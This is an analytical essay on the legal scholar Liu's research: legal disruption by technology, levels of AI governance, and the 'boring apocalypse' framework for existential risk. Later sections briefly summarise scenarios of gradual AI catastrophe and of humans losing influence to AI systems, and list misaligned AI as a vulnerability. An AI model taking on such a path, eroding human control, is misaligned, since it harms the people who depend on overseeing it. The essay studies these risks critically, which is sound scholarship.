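Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model lists possible outcomes but does not indicate which conditions make one more likely than another. They also acknowledge that it does not develop an account of how each outcome changes people's behaviour and leads to further disruption, and that they would need more detail to recognise a disruptive moment while it is happening.

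The last gap is the most serious because the rest of the model depends on it. The article offers two ways of using the model. A cautious analyst can accept that disruption has occurred wherever the legal system has recognised it, but will then always identify it late. A bolder analyst can claim that officials have missed or misunderstood a disruption. Suppose a government blames migrants for unemployment that automation has caused. New limits on migration would fail by the government's own standard, since they would not reduce unemployment. That test works well when officials have stated a clear goal. Otherwise the analyst must rely on a claim about what all human communities need, or on ordinary political principles, and the article does not choose between them.

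Some sceptics argue that existing law will cope. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has pointed out that traffic rules did not need rewriting when cars got electric windows. Courts have also absorbed much larger changes gradually. Liu and colleagues accept that some apparent disruptions are imaginary, but answer that even a law that seems to cope may be weakening indirectly. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders can always respond to an example of a working law by saying that the indirect effects are still to come.

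One of their open questions was how social values change in response to technology, which Hopster and Maas took up in *The Technology Triad*. They observe that ethicists have studied how technology disrupts values and lawyers have studied how it disrupts law, mostly without reading each other's work. They propose a model in which technology, values and regulation all shape one another. This improves on the 2020 model, in which values have no clear place. For example, whether displacement lasts will depend partly on whether people come to see a filter as censorship or as basic hygiene.

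### Finding problems before solving them

Liu and Maas (2021) defend the group's preference for questions over answers most fully in *Solving for X?*. They argue that most work on governing AI starts from clearly defined problems, and that this is necessary but insufficient. Many of the difficulties are "wicked problems", which have no agreed definition and change as people try to solve them. Problem-finding therefore means working out which questions a technology raises before trying to answer any of them.

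*Solving for X?* divides governance into four levels. Level 0 (business as usual) and Level 1 ("governance puzzle-solving") involve solving problems, while Levels 2 and 3 involve finding them. Level 2, "governance disruptor-finding", means looking for developments that could upset governance itself, and Level 3 means charting the long-term paths a society might take.

In the case of deepfakes, a court at Level 0 might treat a damaging fake as ordinary defamation. At Level 1, a legislature might write a statute for the cases that defamation law misses. A researcher at Level 2 would ask what happens to courts and elections when recordings no longer settle disputes. At Level 3, the question would be what sort of public life people want once fakes are easy to make, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse.

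Liu and Maas present the levels as complementary and discuss how work at each can go wrong. They also suggest that there is a "Governance Goldilocks Zone", outside which an issue cannot be governed. This concession is important because finding a problem has limited practical value if no institution can act on it.

The obvious objection is that courts and legislators need answers to particular problems, not only better questions. Judges have to decide the cases before them, and legislators have to specify whom a statute covers. In *Pinning Down an Octopus*, Tomić and Štimac (2025) argue that the European Union's AI Act defines its problem in mainly conceptual terms, which establishes who has jurisdiction but is not enough for effective regulation in practice. They propose an operational framework to supplement that definition. They are criticizing the Act, not Liu's work, but the difficulty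 is greater for an approach that deliberately puts off definitions.

Liu and Maas can reply that they never proposed to abolish problem-solving. That works for research, where some people can look for questions while others draft rules, but it is less helpful to an official who must decide when to stop looking. Virginia's ban may have been narrow, but it was available in 2019, and lawmakers can learn from a narrow law's failures. Problem-finding is most valuable where a mistake would be hard to undo, for example before a government builds a national surveillance system. There is less reason to wait where a legislature can easily amend a bad rule.

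### Work since 2021

Liu has continued to ask why law should be the fixed point to which everything else must adjust. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2022), the announcement of an online talk he gave for the University of Hong Kong's Law and Technology Centre, describes law as "just another moving part" and says that legal disruption reveals ways of regulating that can get around legal safeguards.

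His chapter "Rule-following robots?", in the volume *Law, Technology and Disruption* edited by He (2026), concerns one of these. Its subtitle refers to disruption "through regulatee design and engineering". A regulatee is whoever or whatever a rule applies to. The 2020 article discussed changing a person's surroundings, whereas this chapter discusses designing the regulatee. A simple example is a driverless car that cannot exceed the speed limit. It would prevent many accidents, but it also could not speed to a hospital, and lawmakers often write rules expecting lenient enforcement. Liu's University of Copenhagen profile connects the chapter's ideas with his growing alarm about techniques for influencing minds, so the question evidently extends to human regulatees.

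In an October 2024 interview with the University of Copenhagen, Liu said he studies how regulation and governance will fail. He compared this to red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. He thinks today's challenges come from the solutions to yesterday's problems, an idea that goes back to his thesis on private military companies. "If I am wrong and the system works, then great!" he said. But a false alarm does harm if it persuades a government to delay a rule that would have worked. Policy fellowships have given Liu some contact with people who face such choices, pairing him with an IT adviser at the Danish Society of Engineers and later with a team leader at the aid organisation DanChurchAid.

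In 2023 the Carlsberg Foundation awarded Liu a monograph fellowship of DKK 846,891 for a book that would bring together the work on legal disruption. The foundation's *Why Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) summarizes the book's argument that governments racing to regulate AI have lost sight of why it needs regulation. The book would also describe "the good worlds we can build with AI", a more constructive aim than studying failure, and one that would require Liu to offer some answers. It does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

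## Work on existential risk with Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas

Liu worked on existential risk alongside his research on AI. In 2016, the year the autonomous weapons volume came out, a paper he had written with Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas was first presented at the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. They published it in *Futures* as *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2018). A "boring apocalypse" is a slow collapse that comes from ordinary weaknesses and needs no spectacular cause.

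Liu was drawn to existential risk partly by AI. An early University of Copenhagen profile describes Liu's fascination with how people "might be the architects of our own demise", for example by trying to build artificial intelligence. Maas also worked on AI, while Lauta came from disaster law, from which the article takes its central idea.

### What disaster research contributed

Lauta earned a doctorate at Copenhagen in 2012 and became an associate professor in 2016 at the same centre for international law as Liu. His University of Copenhagen CV lists a 2017 stay at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had organised the conference, and a leading role in Changing Disasters, an interdisciplinary project with DKK 17.9 million in funding. He became the university's prorector for education in June 2022, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Prorector Kristian Cedervall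 Lauta*.

Lauta's *Disaster Law* (2014) starts from a change in how people explain disasters. They once treated an earthquake as an act of God or nature. Researchers now also look at building standards, emergency services and communication, since the same tremor may kill thousands in one city and hardly anyone in another. Lauta similarly told CBS WIRE, a Danish university newspaper, that people become more vulnerable to floods and storms as they crowd into cities and along coasts.

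This change matters to lawyers because the law can hold people responsible for decisions that contribute to a disaster, such as approving the buildings that an earthquake destroys. Assigning blame can also go wrong, as in the case of the L'Aquila Seven, which Lauta's *Dysfunction and Disruption* (2017) cites. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over reassurances given before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, and an appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

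### The complaint about single lethal events

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, an existential catastrophe could leave billions of people alive, for instance under a global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

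In their 2018 article, Liu, Lauta and Maas broadly accept this account of the outcome but dispute how researchers had looked for the ways it could come about. They argue that researchers had concentrated on single events that would lead to it directly and fairly quickly, such as an asteroid impact, a nuclear war or a hostile superintelligence (2024, the reprint in *An Anthology of Global Risk*). Such a "one-hit-KO" would be enough to destroy humanity, but a weakened society might also succumb to a series of smaller shocks.

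The choice of focus affects policy. A government that defines the problem as a pandemic can pay for more vaccine production and feel that it has dealt with the danger. Distrust of health authorities is harder to fix, and the vaccine programme may give politicians an excuse not to try. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that work on hazards alone could produce only "symbolic" safety. The warning is plausible, but they offer no case in which preparing for one catastrophe made a society more fragile overall.

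The complaint describes the field's emphasis fairly well. In 2020, Toby Ord, another leading Oxford philosopher of existential risk, still wrote of catastrophe as "a single decisive event" (quoted in Kasirzadeh 2024, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*). The complaint is less fair to Bostrom. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out, his 2002 paper included a slow "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's core values. Bostrom also remarked that such a process could already matter for policy, because early choices might make its result inevitable.

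### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

To make room for slower routes, Liu and colleagues borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is the weakness in the system it strikes, and exposure is the interface between the two. In the article's shorthand, a hazard is what kills us and a vulnerability is how we die.

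In their example of an earthquake, the tremor is the hazard. It becomes a risk only if a tremor of that strength could bring down buildings or institutions (vulnerability) and if these stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Nobody can prevent the tremor, but a city can strengthen its buildings, and a government can stop people from building on the fault line. The three factors are multiplied because the danger disappears if any one of them is zero, as when a violent earthquake strikes an empty desert.

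According to the article, most research on existential risk had assumed that the hazard must be enormous. The article instead applies the word "existential" to a society's vulnerability and exposure. If a society is vulnerable or exposed enough, an event that nobody would otherwise notice could set off its collapse, though some hazard is still necessary.

As evidence, the article cites historians of collapse, who don't quite agree. Jared Diamond describes decline as slow and drawn out. Niall Ferguson compares a civilisation to a sandcastle that looks stable until one more grain brings it down. The word "boring" therefore suits the long build-up better than the end, which could be abrupt.

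A more serious difficulty is that, under Bostrom's definition, survivors of a collapse would have to be unable ever to recover. Past collapses were regional, and people in the former Western Roman Empire eventually built new states and cities. Liu and colleagues answer that once-separate civilisations have now merged into one, so a failure could spread everywhere. This makes a global collapse easier to imagine, but the article says little about why it would be permanent.

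### Four classes of weakness

The article then sorts vulnerabilities and exposures into four classes. Three of the vulnerability classes correspond to ideas lawyers use when assigning blame.

| Class | How the vulnerability arises | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | From existing at all | The body's constant need for food, water and air | Living on a planet that asteroids can hit |
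| Passive | Omission: nobody acts | No working defence against asteroids | Overfishing |
| Active | Negligence: people act without enough care | Centralised power grids that a solar storm could disable | Deforestation |
| Intentional | Intention: people keep the weakness for a purpose | Missiles ready to launch on a warning that may be false | Nuclear weapons kept for deterrence |

Law can do little about ontological vulnerabilities because it cannot change physics. It is more useful against passive and active vulnerabilities, which may also be built, institutional or cultural. Among the passive ones, the lack of an asteroid defence is a built vulnerability, the lack of an effective global crisis organisation is an institutional one, and the public's habit of laughing off disaster scenarios is a cultural one.

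The intentional class contains the most interesting cases. A country that can launch its missiles within minutes of a warning deliberately accepts a greater chance of accidental war. The article quotes the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who observed that nuclear weapons with no probability of going off would deter nobody. People also choose to remain exposed to danger for the sake of culture, history and home. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans and gave residents incentives to return, although the city remained unsafe.

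The legal labels are less tidy than they look in the table. An omission is a kind of conduct and negligence is a kind of fault, so one failure can be both. An inspector who forgets to check a dam commits a negligent omission, and it is unclear whether that makes the dam's weakness passive or active. Liu and colleagues admit that the line is thin for institutions. For exposure, "passive" means an indirect link and "active" a direct one, but it is hard to see why overfishing is indirect and deforestation direct.

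The labels also don't make anybody liable. Courts normally punish an omission only if the person had a duty to act, and no state has a duty to defend the world against asteroids. Liu had used "passive" and "active" in a similar way in his book, for the two kinds of impunity that explained why courts could not reach a company. With existential risks, a court might not even have a defendant. The labels are more useful to a government deciding whether to build something that is missing, repair something people built badly, or reopen a decision somebody made on purpose.

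### One surveillance system with three effects

The article's main AI example concerns surveillance rather than superintelligence. In it, a government combines automated hacking, satellite sensing, data analysis and autonomous drones. The system might find a small group engineering a pandemic, and so prevent an existential catastrophe.

A totalitarian government could use the same system to identify and target its opponents. Liu and colleagues count this as a new existential risk, particularly if the government also had advanced weapons. The system might also locate nuclear forces that had been safe because they were hidden, such as missile submarines. A country that feared losing these forces in a first strike would have a reason to use them early in a crisis.

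None of this requires an AI more intelligent than people. The article adds that unemployment from automation, frequent cyberattacks and computer-driven propaganda could contribute even less directly. They would not end civilisation, but they could make the public distrustful and governments unwilling to cooperate, which would also make the world worse at handling climate change or synthetic biology.

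The example is good because it shows what a list of hazards would miss. A researcher who studied only pandemics would recommend the surveillance system, while one who studied only nuclear war might oppose it. The article recommends that they talk to each other, but it gives no advice on whether a government should build the system.

### Problems with the formula

Liu, Lauta and Maas concede in a footnote that the formula is "not a mathematically valid equation". It has no units, and nobody knows how to measure a civilisation's vulnerability. This would be harmless if the formula were only a reminder to consider three factors, but they also suggest that shifting attention between the factors could lower the overall risk. Knowing whether it would requires at least rough quantities.

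The factors also affect each other. Suppose new levees halve the chance that a storm floods a city, and the population behind them then doubles. Vulnerability has halved but exposure has doubled, so the expected number of people flooded is unchanged, although an assessment of the levees alone would show an improvement.

AI is the hardest case to place. The article lists misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability and AI in general as an indirect exposure. Elsewhere it names AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards, so AI falls under all three factors. Calling misaligned AI intentional is especially odd, since hardly anyone wants it. The overlap can be defended, because a technology may be dangerous in itself and also something a society depends on too heavily, but it makes "AI" too broad a category to classify. A narrower entry, such as a power grid that one AI system runs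 with no manual backup, would have a clear place in the table.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The first is that some hazards would overwhelm any preparation. If a physics experiment made the region around Earth uninhabitable, strong institutions would not help, and the only sensible policy would be to prevent the accident. The second is that an attempt to remove one vulnerability may create another, just as medical treatment can itself cause harm, which doctors call iatrogenesis.

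Their table, for example, lists stratospheric aerosol injection as an active vulnerability, although its purpose is to reduce a danger. In this technique, aircraft would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. The particles would not remove any carbon dioxide, so if a war or an economic crisis stopped the flights, much of the warming the particles had offset could return quickly.

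### Covid-19 as a test

Liu, Lauta and Maas returned to the model in *Apocalypse Now?* (2020), using Covid-19 to "test and refine" it. In the 2018 article, they had examined how ordinary weaknesses might lead to the end of civilisation. They now applied the three factors to an ongoing disaster, and considered how the interplay of these factors could cause a particular disaster or magnify its effects. They also examined why international law and institutions had fallen short, and what this revealed about their resilience in a worse crisis. This put institutional vulnerability near the centre of the analysis.

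Covid-19 fit the model in several ways. The 2018 article had listed commercial travel networks, physical greetings and distrust of the authorities as vulnerabilities in a pandemic. Scientists had warned of coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, so ignorance of the hazard was not the main problem.

The pandemic was, however, a limited test of the larger claim. It killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country, yet civilisation did not come close to collapse. It is good evidence that social weaknesses make a disaster worse, but no evidence that a moderate shock can become an existential one. A sceptic could reasonably take the recovery as a sign that modern societies are tougher than the model implies.

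### Reception and later work on gradual AI risk

At first, few people used the framework. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the dominant school in the field, which they called "techno-utopian" because it measures catastrophe against a future of enormous technological achievement. They named the 2018 article as one of the few attempts at an alternative and counted 24 citations of it by May 2021, compared with a combined 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk. They called the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers had had many more years to collect citations.

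They also observed that the alternatives offered no new definition of existential risk. This criticism is correct, and it matters because on Bostrom's account, as Cremer and Kemp explain it, a world that stayed fair and sustainable for a billion years without major technological progress would count as a catastrophe. Liu, Lauta and Maas changed the account of how disaster could come about but kept this view of what counts as one. In their article, they repeatedly list the curtailment of technology alongside extinction as an outcome to avoid, without asking whether people would agree.

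By 2024 the framework's standing had improved. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, SJ Beard and Tom Hobson introduced the reprint as a sketch of a "now widely adopted approach" and pointed to other chapters that use it. The praise came from a sympathetic source, since according to the headnote the paper came out of the Cambridge centre's own conference, and both Lauta and Maas had spent time at the centre. But the field had moved in the same direction. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review for the UN's disaster risk office and the International Science Council, describes a recent wave of research that treats catastrophe as a property of complex, connected systems and pays more attention to critical vulnerabilities. Liu and his co-authors had asked for this kind of work, though one article cannot account for so broad a change.

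The idea has also returned in research on AI, apparently with little direct influence from the 2018 article. Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" AI catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. This is very close to a boring apocalypse. Kasirzadeh does not cite the 2018 article, though the acknowledgements thank Maas for feedback. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses only Bostrom, the blogger Scott Alexander and Kasirzadeh as philosophical predecessors. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, calls them a new class.

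Kasirzadeh is more specific about how things would go wrong. A small disturbance spreads through a network, feedback amplifies it, and at some threshold the whole system changes state. In an imagined 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs reinforce one another. In the 2018 formula's terms, these disruptions raise vulnerability until a modest hazard is enough to cause a catastrophe. The scenario is still a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations and better ways to recognise dangerous thresholds.

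*Gradual Disempowerment* fits the formula less well. It describes people gradually losing influence over society as AI systems outperform them in one area after another. This process could itself be the catastrophe, with no outside shock needed at the end. The 2018 article required some external hazard, however small, and this scenario suggests that the requirement was too strict.

### Teaching and the turn to climate geoengineering

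Alongside RoboLaw, Liu and a colleague started a course called Existential Risks and the Law. He later planned another, Policy and Governance for Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks, for the political science department's programme in security risk management from autumn 2021. His University of Copenhagen profile describes it as one of very few such courses in the world. According to the profile, he is less interested in spectacular hazards than in how bad governance, including rules that governments are adopting now, can contribute to civilisational decline.

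More recently, Liu has "pivoted strongly" to climate geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming, and offers a master's elective on it to students of law and social science. He expects that "overshoot", in which temperatures pass the agreed limits, will make geoengineering seem justified, and he thinks its governance needs urgent attention. The profile lists two articles in preparation. One is about "constituting the Anthropocene" (the Anthropocene is a proposed name for an age in which humans shape the whole planet). The other uses Gaia (the idea of Earth as a self-regulating system) and generation starships (on which people would be born and die during the voyage) as metaphors.

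Aerosol injection would make the question from the 2018 table a practical one. A government would have to weigh the warming it avoided against the danger of the injections stopping suddenly decades later, and it could not use the formula to compare the two without numbers.
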